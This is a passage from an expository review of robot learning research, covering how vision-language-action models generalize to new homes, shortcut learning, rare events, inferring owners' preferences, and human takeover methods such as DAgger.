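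Video of people at work is one cheaper source. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) added 45,900 hours of first-person video, with estimates of the wearer's hand movements, to 14,600 hours of robot data. Average success on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. In this test the robot also received a picture of the intended result, which is more help than a spoken command. The gain from human video was far larger when the researchers also trained the robot on its tasks and then changed the tablecloth and lighting. Average success across four tasks was 2.5% without the human video and 67.5% with it.

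Ma and colleagues also found that success rose faster when they added hours from new tasks and scenes than when they added hours from the same tasks and scenes. After reviewing 183 contributions, Sa, Park and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* that variety improves performance in new settings more reliably than dataset size does.

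These results support the data camp's central claim that robots trained in enough varied places do better in new ones. But without preparation, the robots succeeded only 30% to 44% of the time, well short of what an owner would accept from a robot that carries coffee.

### Changing one thing at a time

Testing a robot in a new home changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a failure. Simulated tests can change one thing at a time. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which vision-language-action models now score above 90%. Those scores are less impressive than they seem because, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with objects moved too slightly to see.

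*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on the standard tasks on versions of the tests altered in seven ways. The table gives the success rate of three models after each change, with the drop in percentage points in brackets. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, and π0 preceded π0.5.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
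| Camera position or angle | 59.7% (−37.4) | 15.8% (−78.4) | 66.4% (−19.1) |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% (−59.9) | 6.6% (−87.6) | 24.8% (−60.7) |
| Wording of the command | 81.5% (−15.6) | 61.0% (−33.2) | 63.3% (−22.2) |
| Lighting | 85.8% (−11.3) | 79.6% (−14.6) | 73.0% (−12.5) |
| Background textures | 92.4% (−4.7) | 78.5% (−15.7) | 67.7% (−17.8) |
| Image noise | 76.7% (−20.4) | 79.4% (−14.8) | 75.8% (−9.7) |
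| Layout of objects | 77.1% (−20.0) | 70.4% (−23.8) | 70.3% (−15.2) |

Some of the camera changes were drastic, moving the camera to twice its normal distance or swinging it by as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A robot that carries its own cameras would rarely face such a change unless it parked in an odd place. A second camera on the wrist also helped a lot. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT's score under camera changes fell to 16.8%. The drops after a change in the arm's starting pose are more worrying, because an arm in a home will seldom start from exactly the same pose.

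The layout figures combine two changes. Adding objects to the table did little harm to several models, but moving the object the robot had to pick up did much more. Zhou and colleagues found an extreme form of the same weakness. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units. π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance. In one group of tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time after position changes, while the other two models scored zero.

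The drops under new wording were modest because the words had little influence on the robot's actions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank command, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, with both in the scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually carried on with the original task. Such a robot might behave no differently if its owner told it to keep the mug away from the laptop.

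All of these models had their final training on a narrow set of simulated demonstrations, so the results partly reflect how such training affects a model that was first trained broadly. Newer models do better. AgiBot reports in *GE-Act 2.0* that its model picked out objects correctly by name, colour, shape or position in at least 90% of trials, and that it followed instructions that contradicted what it was already doing. On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average of 87.8%, and 96.2% after changes to the robot's starting pose, which had been the worst case for many models a year earlier. But the same model scored only 60.9% after camera changes and 58.4% after layout changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that another new model did well with noisy images but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. A buyer who saw only the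 higher averages would not know which change in the room could stop the robot working.

More varied data can close some of these gaps. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs with many of the variations built in and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed starting poses. This remedy also requires someone to know in advance what will vary, and the benchmark covers only the seven kinds of change its designers thought of. Preparing for each change separately is not enough either, because pairs of changes reduced performance more than their separate effects predicted.

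### Why more of the same recordings may not help

Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described one underlying problem in 2019 and called it causal confusion. Their example was a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking very well, so a cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out. Once the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the policy may never start to brake. It would drive better if it couldn't see the dashboard, even though it would have less information.

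Longer recordings of the same kind do not remove the confusion, because the light and the pedestrian keep appearing together. De Haan and his colleagues resolved it with a small amount of interaction. The learner either tried out candidate policies or asked an expert what to do in chosen situations, and used the results to identify which cues mattered.

Large collections of robot data contain many misleading cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment the command to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a coke can instead, a task that occurs in only one of the collection's component datasets. Each laboratory had recorded its own tasks in its own rooms from its own camera angles. A policy can therefore use the look of a room to identify which dataset an episode came from,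 and so predict the task without using the command.

The strength of this shortcut can be calculated in a simple case. Let $u$ stand for what ought to determine the action, such as the position of the mug, and $v$ for something that ought not to, such as the camera angle. Suppose two laboratories contribute equally, have no mug positions or camera angles in common, and each vary the two independently. Xing and colleagues prove that the link between $u$ and $v$ in the combined data, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (each determines the other), is

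$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of mug positions and camera angles in both laboratories, in bits. With $k$ equally common values, the variety is $\log_2 k$ bits.

If each laboratory used one mug position and one camera angle, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, so the mug's position can be predicted from the camera angle alone. With four positions and four angles in each laboratory, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. With sixteen of each, it is still 0.2. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the formula, so recording ten times as many episodes with the same set-ups would leave the shortcut exactly as strong. The shortcut weakens faster when the laboratories share positions and angles, and it disappears when their ranges coincide completely.

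A small amount of well-chosen data can therefore be very effective. Xing and colleagues trained π0 further on a real arm, using one object filmed from one angle and another object filmed from a second angle. When they swapped the angles, the policy tended to go for the object it had seen from that angle in training, and it succeeded in only 20% of tests. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles. The policy stopped choosing objects by camera angle, and success on the swapped tests rose to 75%, although the new demonstrations included neither swapped pairing.

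More varied demonstrations can also make a robot less able to handle unfamiliar situations. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave every task its own angle. This created new shortcuts linking angle to task, and success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero.

Xing and colleagues conclude that adding more data as fragmented as Open X-Embodiment can harm a policy, but they overstate their case by citing π0.5 as a leading model that largely avoided the collection. According to *π0.5*, the company used Open X-Embodiment in the first stage of training, together with its own laboratory recordings, and performance fell significantly when it left out all the laboratory data. Fragmented recordings evidently can help a model that also learns from better-connected ones. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which shortcuts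 policies learn from the full collection.

### Events too rare to record

Even a well-designed dataset is finite. Suppose the mug's handle breaks off on one trip in 100,000. If a company records 50,000 trips at random, the probability that none of them contains a broken handle is

$$(1-10^{-5})^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61.$$

Recording about 300,000 trips would give a 95% chance of capturing at least one broken handle, and a single example might be too little for a policy to learn from. But 10,000 robots making ten trips a day each would together encounter a broken handle about once a day.

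One such event may not matter much, but many kinds of rare event can happen in a home. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring on one trip in 100,000, the 50,000 recordings would miss about 607 of them on average. A robot would then encounter an unrecorded kind of event on about one trip in 165, or roughly every two and a half weeks at ten trips a day.

With a million random trips, the expected number of missing kinds would fall to 0.05. In principle, then, enough data can cover events of any given frequency, although still rarer events would remain missing. The calculation also gives only the chance that an event is unrecorded. The robot may still handle an unrecorded event well, because a policy that has learned to put down an awkward load gently may do the same with a broken mug.

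It also assumes that the trips are independent, but real recordings come in clusters. If a hazard, such as an unusually unstable table, exists in only one home in a thousand, a dataset from 104 homes has about a 90% chance of missing it, however many demonstrations people record in each home. This is another reason the number of places matters more than the number of hours.

People who record demonstrations also try to avoid hazards, for example by clearing cables off the floor and keeping hot coffee away from children. If their care makes a hazard ten times rarer in the recordings than in the robot's later work, the chance that 50,000 recordings contain no example of it rises from 0.61 to 0.95. Recordings of recoveries are rarer still, because something has to go wrong and the person then has to put it right.

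Developers then often remove some of the few examples they have of things going wrong. For the last stage of training, Physical Intelligence kept only successful episodes below a certain length, according to *π0.5*. A rule like that could discard a run in which someone dropped a cup, fetched a cloth and finished late. To remove tracking errors, Ma and colleagues cut moments when a hand jumped abruptly, which might also remove a real grab at a falling glass. AgiBot, by contrast, can use failed attempts and recordings from robots at work to train the part of its system that learns which movement turns one scene into the next, because a failed grasp still shows what the movement did.

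*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) argues that central collection cannot cover the range of objects and homes, and that robots should draw on varied data from communities of users. Robots can also gather data by practising without a teacher, which Sa and colleagues regard as the emerging way to overcome the limits of demonstrations. A robot that practises makes its own mistakes, so it gains experience of recovering from them, which careful demonstrators rarely record. But practising with hot coffee near a child would create the danger that the demonstrators avoided.

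### A general model in charge of ready-made skills

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no demonstrations of the new kitchen. The system, from Stanford University and Caltech, uses GPT Astra, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, to control a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The model chooses from a library of existing skills rather than outputting movements. The skills are walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of one.

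The robot first explores the kitchen, and the model selects where it looks. From the camera images and laser scans, the model builds a simulated copy of the room, which serves as a map of things the robot can no longer see. When a person gives a command, the model selects a skill and a target, receives a report on the result, and selects the next step. In one task, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person asked for medicine that was out of view, and the robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, opened it and handed over the medicine. Huh and colleagues had collected no training data in that kitchen and trained no further policy for it.

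If this works reliably, it separates the problem of covering individual skills from that of covering their combinations. Nobody has to demonstrate every combination of cartons, drawers and requests, because the general model has broad knowledge of kitchens and can combine the skills itself. A robot can also handle many surprises at this level, for example by trying another drawer when the first is empty. It does this by looking around, which lets it adapt on site without a larger demonstration dataset or a human teacher. Baraka and colleagues give this kind of adaptation little weight.

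The robot still needs skills that work in the physical situation it faces. A general model may recognise an unfamiliar handle, but the robot also needs a movement that opens it, and unfamiliar handles were among the persistent failures of π0.5. A planner that chooses one skill after another is also poorly suited to fast events. If a cup begins to slip, the skill already running has to respond, because the cup would land before the planner could choose another.

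General models seem to have become better at planning. In 2025, Physical Intelligence had GPT-4 choose subtasks for its robots without training it on robot data, and it did worse than every other planner the company tried. π0.5 did best when it chose its own subtasks, beating even a human expert. HomeBody uses a much newer general model with a memory of the room, but it was tested on a different robot and different tasks, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much planning has improved.

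A filmed demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once. That is enough to refute a claim that a robot needs new training for every new kitchen, but not to estimate how often the robot would succeed in the next one. Estimating a success rate requires counting all attempts, including failures, and researchers naturally publish runs that worked. HomeBody's videos cover two tasks in one kitchen. The clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer plays at 14 times real speed and then at 4 times, so the robot is still slow at this task.

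In the medicine task, the person asked for "my medicine", and the robot could find it by remembering where it had seen medicine. If two people in a home kept their tablets in the same drawer, the robot would also have to know who was asking and which tablets were theirs, which a better map would not include.

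## Why demonstrations do not settle what a particular person wants

A demonstration records what a person did but not why. To do what she wants in a new situation, a robot has to work out her reasons, such as how much she minds it carrying hot coffee over her laptop. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

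In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell describe the main difficulty, which they call degeneracy. The same observed behaviour can be optimal under many reward functions, including one that gives zero for everything and so makes all behaviours equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rule of thumb excludes the zero reward, but the person's real reasons may still be different.

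### What a clear table cannot reveal

A very small reward function is enough to show the problem with the mug. Score each trip by

$$R = -L - w\,c,$$

where $L$ is the length of the path in metres and $c$ is 1 if the mug passes over the laptop and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w \ge 0$ expresses how much the owner minds. It is also in metres, because it is the extra distance she would accept to keep coffee away from the laptop. Suppose the direct path is 1.0 m long and crosses the place where the laptop usually stands, while a detour around that place is 1.4 m long.

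| Situation and path | Score for a careless owner ($w=0$) | Score for a careful owner ($w=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear table, direct path | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Clear table, detour | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Laptop present, direct path | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Laptop present, detour | −1.4 | −1.4 |

On a clear table, $c$ is always 0, so the direct path wins for every value of $w$. Recordings of clear tables therefore provide no information about $w$, however many there are. With the laptop present, the detour is better when $-1.4 > -1.0 - w$, or $w > 0.4$.

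People do not always take the path they like best, but their inconsistency does not help here. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a common model in which the probability of a path rises exponentially with its score. If these two paths are the only options, a person at a clear table takes the direct one with probability

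$$\frac{e^{-1.0}}{e^{-1.0}+e^{-1.4}} \approx 0.60,$$

whatever her $w$. With the laptop present, the careful owner takes the detour about 65% of the time and the careless owner about 40%, so their recordings begin to differ.

Even then, a consistent owner who takes the detour reveals only that her $w$ is above 0.4, so it could be 0.5 or 5. The difference would matter on a cluttered table where the only way round is 2.0 m long, because an owner with $w = 0.5$ would rather cross the laptop, while an owner with $w = 5$ would still go round.

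Amin, Jiang and Singh prove a general version of this in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Watching a person do a single task can never identify her reward function, but a learner that can choose the tasks can identify it to any precision through a kind of binary search. If $w$ lies between 0 and 2, the learner sets up a table where the detour is 1.0 m longer than the direct path, observes which way the person goes, and discards half the range. After seven such demonstrations, the remaining range is less than 2 cm wide. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) similarly conclude that when behaviour is partly random, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

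Ambiguity alone is therefore a weak argument for live teaching, because a manufacturer could in principle ask each new owner to carry a mug across seven carefully arranged tables. In practice, a robot can rarely choose what its owner does, and homes contain far more than one thing to care about. Amin and colleagues show that when the robot doesn't choose the tasks, the number of mistakes must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to the number of unknown weights. They also note that repeated, similar tasks do little harm, because the robot can copy what it saw. A robot's ignorance of its owner's $w$ does no harm while her table is clear, but it does once she leaves her laptop out.

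### What happens when many people's recordings are pooled

Suppose now that the laptop is on the table in every recording, but the recordings come from many people, 70% of whom carry the mug straight over the laptop. Unless the files identify the demonstrators, a policy trained to reproduce the recorded behaviour will do the same on about 70% of trips for every owner, including a careful one who wants coffee kept away from her keyboard. More recordings from the same population would make the 70% estimate more precise, but would not show what she wants.

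Her average score is $0.7 \times (-2.0) + 0.3 \times (-1.4) = -1.82$, although she could have had −1.4. The careless owner also loses a little, scoring −1.12 instead of −1.0, because the robot sometimes makes detours he doesn't need. A policy that always took the most common route would suit him perfectly but give her −2.0 on every trip. Fitting one value of $w$ to everybody has the same problem. If $w$ is below 0.4, the robot always crosses the laptop, which is the wrong path for 30% of owners. If $w$ is above 0.4, it never does, which is wrong for the other 70%.

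Averaging the actions can be worse than either. If the detour consists of two straight legs of 0.7 m, its midpoint lies 49 cm to the side of the direct path. A policy that minimises squared error looks for the sideways position $x$, in centimetres, that minimises

$$0.7\,x^2 + 0.3\,(x-49)^2.$$

The answer is $0.3 \times 49$, or about 15 cm. If the laptop extends 20 cm to that side, the mug still passes over it, and the path is now 1.04 m long. The careful owner scores this path −2.04 and the careless owner scores it −1.04, so both would have preferred the direct path. A policy that learns a distribution over actions avoids this path, but it still reproduces the 70:30 mix.

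### Preferences, mistakes and awkward joysticks

The 70% may not all be careless. Someone steering the arm through a camera image may have misjudged where the laptop was. Someone else may have taken the straight line because a wide swing was slow and awkward with the joystick, although she would have gone round the laptop if she had carried the mug herself. A robot should respect a preference, even an unusual one, but it should not copy a mistake, and it has no reason to copy a path chosen only because of a joystick that it doesn't use.

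Recording more trips reduces the effect of slips, because slips vary from trip to trip and the model of noisy choices allows for them. But if the joystick makes everyone cut the corner, it biases every recording in the same direction, and the estimate of $w$ comes out too low. More recordings with the same joystick only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Recording some trips another way, such as by guiding the arm by hand, would reveal this bias.

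Baraka and colleagues add that demonstrations require a teacher who can perform the task. A person with a hand tremor may want the mug carried perfectly level but be unable to demonstrate how. She could still say what she wants, or recognise when the robot has carried the mug well.

### Personalising without a live teacher

Those who favour large datasets have a good reply to the pooling problem. A developer can train a policy $\pi(a \mid s, u)$, where $u$ describes the user, instead of one policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ for everybody. The description $u$ might be a name, a written profile or a few examples of what the user likes. If $u$ distinguishes careful demonstrators from careless ones, the 70:30 mix splits into two consistent groups. The pooled recordings then become useful because they contain both ways of carrying a mug, and a new owner only has to show which one she wants, perhaps in a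 single trip with the laptop in place.

This would not be interactive learning as Baraka and colleagues define it. It would not undermine their claim that robots need to adapt to individuals, but it would remove much of the reason to use live teaching for that.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system could learn how a particular user wants a room tidied from a few typed examples, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and black shirts in the closet. A large language model summarised the examples as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet) and applied it to new objects. On 96 written scenarios, each with 4 to 10 examples, the system chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. Accuracy was 78.5% when the model went straight from the examples to an answer without summarising them. With no examples, it fell to 45.6%, because the model's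 common-sense choices were sensible but often weren't what the particular user wanted.

On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object the cameras had located, given the category the system had assigned to it. The failures came from overlooking, misidentifying or fumbling objects, so in 2023 inferring the preference looked easier than perceiving and handling the objects.

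### Real people's cupboards are harder

Those scenarios followed rules the researchers had written. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected arrangements from 72 people recruited online. Each person arranged six sets of objects in a picture of the same pantry, fridge, cabinet, dresser or shelf. The people differed more from one another than the written rules did, and each person was also less consistent. Someone might put peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions and be content with both.

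Each system had to predict where a person would put objects in one arrangement, given the other five. A version of TidyBot got 44% right, using only one of the five examples. The researchers' own system, ContextSortLM, got 59% right, using all five and allowing several acceptable places for each kind of object. These figures somewhat understate how well the systems did, because putting an object on a second acceptable shelf counted as an error. The 108 online raters who compared the results of four systems found few clear differences, which suggests that people tolerate a good deal of variation. Still, depending on the type of furniture, only 38% to 61% of raters thought ContextSortLM's arrangement matched the person's preferences perfectly.

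ContextSortLM did poorly in crowded cupboards, where it sometimes grouped objects that had little in common. It could also treat a stray placement as a habit, such as a coffee mug someone had once left in the fridge. Here again, mistakes are hard to tell from preferences, and five examples are too few to separate them by how often a placement is repeated.

In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) trained a small model for each user on the same five arrangements. It passes an object to a language model only when its two best guesses are nearly tied, which raised accuracy to 61% while sending under a quarter of the objects to the language model. They then built a harder test with whole rooms, in which some objects should stay where they are because the user doesn't want them put away in that room. Overall accuracy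 was 39%, and for objects that did belong somewhere, the system found the right surface only 25% of the time. The lower accuracy shows that the problem gets harder with more furniture. It doesn't measure how satisfied an owner would be, because a language model invented the users in the second test and Collin and Ayub ran no trials with real people or robots.

None of these tests measures what asking the user would add. Ramachandruni and Chernova included a system designed to ask questions, but they ran it without its questions, and it scored 53%.

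A better description of the user might also help. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind how people arrange things: practical use of space, habit and convenience, keeping related things together, and common sense. A robot could store the weight a user gives to each, as it could store $w$, but the list would not cover a user who cared about something else.

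### Preferences about how the robot moves

A person may care about how a robot carries a mug as well as which shelf it puts a jar on. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences about how a task is done in simulation by adding a stated preference to each command. The robot might have to put a mug on the table while keeping away from one area, or set it down with the handle facing outward. Some commands gave the preference as a description of the user. For example, if the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put a coaster under the mug.

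Without special training, the vision-language-action model π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about motion but scored only 24.4% for satisfying the preference. The 24.4% is an average score, not the share of runs that satisfied the preference. Each completed run earned 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for the preference, and each failed run earned 0. If every completed run had earned ¼, the average would be 24.4%. The model evidently did the tasks in its usual way, and the words stating the preference had little effect.

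Li and colleagues then trained π0.5 further on demonstrations that followed the preferences. The table shows its satisfaction scores.

| Kind of preference | Before this training | After it, in familiar layouts | After it, in new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the arm moves | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| How it performs a skill, such as placing | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Choices that follow from a user profile | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

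Across all preferences, satisfaction was 82.5% in familiar layouts and 28.4% in new ones. Much of the drop came from unfinished tasks, since the completion rate fell from 85% to 37%. Among completed runs, the average preference score fell less, from about 97% to 76%. The trained model had learned something general about the preferences but often could not carry them out in a new layout.

Planning software generated the demonstrations, more than 100 per task on average, which is more than any owner would supply. A manufacturer could generate demonstrations of common preferences in the same way, and each owner could then state her own preference in a sentence. As with unseen rooms in general, adding more layouts helped more than adding more demonstrations in each layout. Adding demonstrations without any preference in the same layouts also helped, probably because the contrast shows which part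 of the behaviour results from the preference.

### Remembering who wants what

An owner should not have to repeat the same request every morning. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a system that stores what users say about their habits and applies it in later conversations. In tests with a real robot arm making sandwiches, the system used its memory to choose the right next step in 24 of 24 attempts, and in 20 of 24 after users revised their preferences. These figures cover only the choice of step, not whether the arm carried it out, and a system that failed one time in ten would still have about an 8% chance of a perfect score in 24 attempts. The four errors after revision deserve more attention, because people change their minds, and a robot that acts confidently on outdated preferences can be more annoying than one that has stored none.

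A profile is also useful only if the robot can match it to the right person. *MMPB* (2025) tested 23 vision-language models and found that they struggled to account for a particular user's belongings and preferences in pictures. Commercial models also tended to avoid personalisation that involved people, because of their safety training. Newer models may do better.

Even if a robot recognises everyone, two people may want different things from the same trip. When Li and colleagues gave their trained model pairs of incompatible preferences, satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%, although following either preference counted as correct. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of runs, followed the preference in 29%, and did neither in 37.5%. A person given such instructions would probably ask which one to follow, but the robot could not ask in this benchmark.

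## Human takeovers while the robot is working

A person watching a robot work can show it what to do in a situation it has just reached by itself. If the mug drifts to 15 cm from the laptop, she can steer it back to 20 cm and let go, which gives the robot an example of a recovery. She can do the same when the laptop is somewhere new, or when she wants a wider gap than most people do. But every takeover requires someone's attention, so a developer needs to know whether it teaches the robot more than another ordinary demonstration would.

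### Labelling the situations the robot reaches

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the standard algorithm in 2011. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", and it works like this:

1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert say which action she would have taken in each of those situations.
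4. Add these pairs of situations and actions to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can share control with the policy so that a very poor policy doesn't spend every run in hopeless situations. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that performed best.

The expert's labels do not steer the robot during the run. At 17 cm from the laptop, the policy may turn the mug the wrong way while the expert labels the correct action as turning it back. The mug then reaches 15 cm, and the expert labels that situation too. Retraining then gives the policy examples of what to do at both distances.

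Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved a bound on the result. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the error of the single policy that best fits the expert's labels, averaged over the situations reached in all $N$ rounds. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls every step after it. With enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an expected cost that exceeds the expert's by no more than about

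$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N,$$

plus a remainder that shrinks with further rounds.

The corresponding bound for copied recordings was $\varepsilon T^2$. DAgger replaces one factor of $T$ with $u$, so the improvement depends on whether an expert could undo the robot's mistakes. On the same 100-step trip with an error rate of 0.001, if the expert could put a drifting mug back on course in one step, $u$ is 1 and the formula gives 0.1. If a wrong action tips out the coffee and every remaining step counts as a failure, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the formula gives 10, the same as for recordings alone.

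DAgger also has to let an imperfect policy make mistakes in order to collect them, which is risky when the robot is handling a full mug. Foster and colleagues showed that live advice does not beat good recordings on every task, so the size of the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

### Who decides when to switch

Step 3 is difficult for people. With a car or a small drone, the expert can watch the recorded view and move a wheel or joystick as if she were in control. Wu, Shentu and colleagues point out in *RoboCopilot* (2025) that there is no obvious way to do this with a two-armed robot. Their robot has 20 degrees of freedom, so the expert would have to supply 20 numbers for every labelled moment. People also steer by watching the effect of one movement and adjusting the next, but the expert's labels don't move the arm, so she cannot see whether a correction was too strong.

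Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), introduced in 2019, avoids this problem. The person watches the robot, takes full control when she sees fit, and hands it back when the trouble is over. Her commands move the arm while she is in control, so she can steer normally. The software adds her actions from these periods to the training data.

This convenience weakens the theoretical guarantee, because DAgger's proof relies on expert labels for the situations the policy reaches, and HG-DAgger has labels only for the stretches when the person was steering. If she doesn't notice the drifting mug until 10 cm, the data contain no correction for 17 cm or 15 cm. She also has to watch constantly, even during the many trips that need no help.

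Taking over can be awkward or even unsafe for the operator if the joystick or exoskeleton is in a different position from the robot's arm. Wu and colleagues built a pair of small control arms that copy the robot's posture while the policy controls the robot, so the operator can take hold of them at any moment without a jump in position. The control arms also transmit the forces on the robot to the operator at reduced strength.

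Other methods have the robot request help, which frees the person from constant watching. ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, calls the person when a situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several separately trained copies of the policy disagree about the next action, and risk by a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will still complete the task. The developer limits how often the robot may interrupt, and the method adjusts its novelty and risk thresholds to fit.

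*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a different trigger and lets a few operators serve several robots. Its detector encodes the camera views so far with the policy's own network and compares the resulting sequence with every recorded demonstration. If even the closest demonstration differs by more than is usual for successful runs, the robot joins a queue for help and the next idle operator takes over.

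They report that the detector was nearly 95% accurate on average over four tasks: pouring marbles, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. In a separate comparison, the detector scored 94.5% on the marbles but 80.2% on the mug, where it missed 22% of the failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of the successful runs. Some alarms also come late, because the detector responds only after the robot has visibly strayed.

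A late alarm is a particular problem when the mistake is hard to undo. If the robot fails to hang the mug, the mug may fall and land on its side, and then even a human operator struggles to finish the job. In ARMADA, the robot retraces its movements to an earlier point while a person puts the mug back where it was, and the person then demonstrates from there. Resetting the scene by hand keeps $u$ in DAgger's bound small during training, but a person can't undo a spill on a laptop this way when the robot is in actual use.

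Yu and colleagues started with 50 demonstrations per task and retrained the policy twice on data from its own runs. The success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain from Sirius, an older takeover method that needs constant supervision. The human intervention rate fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, though it started higher than Sirius's because of the rewinding. The system collected more than twice as much takeover data with three robots running at once as it did with one in the same time.

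The policy still sometimes misjudged how far the mug had turned or how deeply the gripper held it, and Yu and colleagues doubt that more corrections can fully fix such perception errors. They compared one takeover method with another, so their results don't show how the robot would have done with extra demonstrations instead.

### Takeovers against extra demonstrations

Wu and colleagues made that comparison with equal numbers of recorded runs. One group of policies learned only from demonstrations. The other group started with 10 to 15 demonstrations, and in the remaining runs the policy worked until a person had to take over.

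| Task | Recorded runs | Success with demonstrations only | Success with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put aluminium beams in a bin | 36 | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Drive to a distant bin and put a beam in it | 20 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| "Cook" a tomato in a toy kitchen | 45 | 0% | 30% |

In the kitchen task, the robot had to open a cabinet, take out a tomato, put it in a pot and turn the correct dial. After 15 demonstrations, the robot completed the whole sequence in 5% of trials. Thirty more demonstrations did not improve this rate, while 30 runs with takeovers raised it to 30%.

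The takeover runs also needed less steering than the demonstrations. People operated the robot for about 10,800 of the roughly 20,800 recorded steps (52%), compared with about 25,700 steps for the 45 demonstrations. The operator still had to watch the robot during the remaining steps of the takeover runs.

The tests were small. In the first task, Wu and colleagues tried each policy at 18 marked positions, so the difference between 66.7% and 77.7% is two successes. Their simulations, in which a trained network stood in for the person, also suggest that the advantage of takeovers depends on the task. On a two-armed transport task with 20 runs, the success rate was 97% with takeovers and 70% with demonstrations from the same network. On an easier task with a can and 40 runs, both methods reached 93%.

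Part of the gain may come from choosing the robot's starting positions. Wu and colleagues noticed that operators learned which starting positions made the current policy fail and set up more runs from them. People recording ordinary demonstrations could choose starting positions the same way, after watching the robot fail a few times. The experiments do not separate the benefit of the takeover from the benefit of knowing where the robot needs help.

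Results also depend on how the developer uses the corrections. The figures in the table come from policies trained from scratch on the finished dataset. When Wu and colleagues kept updating one policy as corrections arrived, success on the distant-bin task was 75.0%, compared with 91.7% for the policy trained from scratch. A robot that learns from each correction as it arrives may therefore perform worse than one whose maker retrains it from scratch from time to time.

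Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide another, rougher comparison in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. They trained X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations of each task, then added five episodes in which a person corrected the robot, sometimes more than once. Their method is called PHIL. Each figure below comes from 25 trials, so one trial is worth 4 percentage points.

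| Training data | Fold a towel | Put a carrot in a pot on the stove | Put a lemon in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | 32% | 40% | 0% |
| 30 demonstrations | 60% | 56% | 0% |
| 10 demonstrations and 5 correction episodes, used as in HG-DAgger | 32% | 56% | 68% |
| 10 demonstrations and 5 correction episodes, used as in PHIL | 64% | 56% | 92% |

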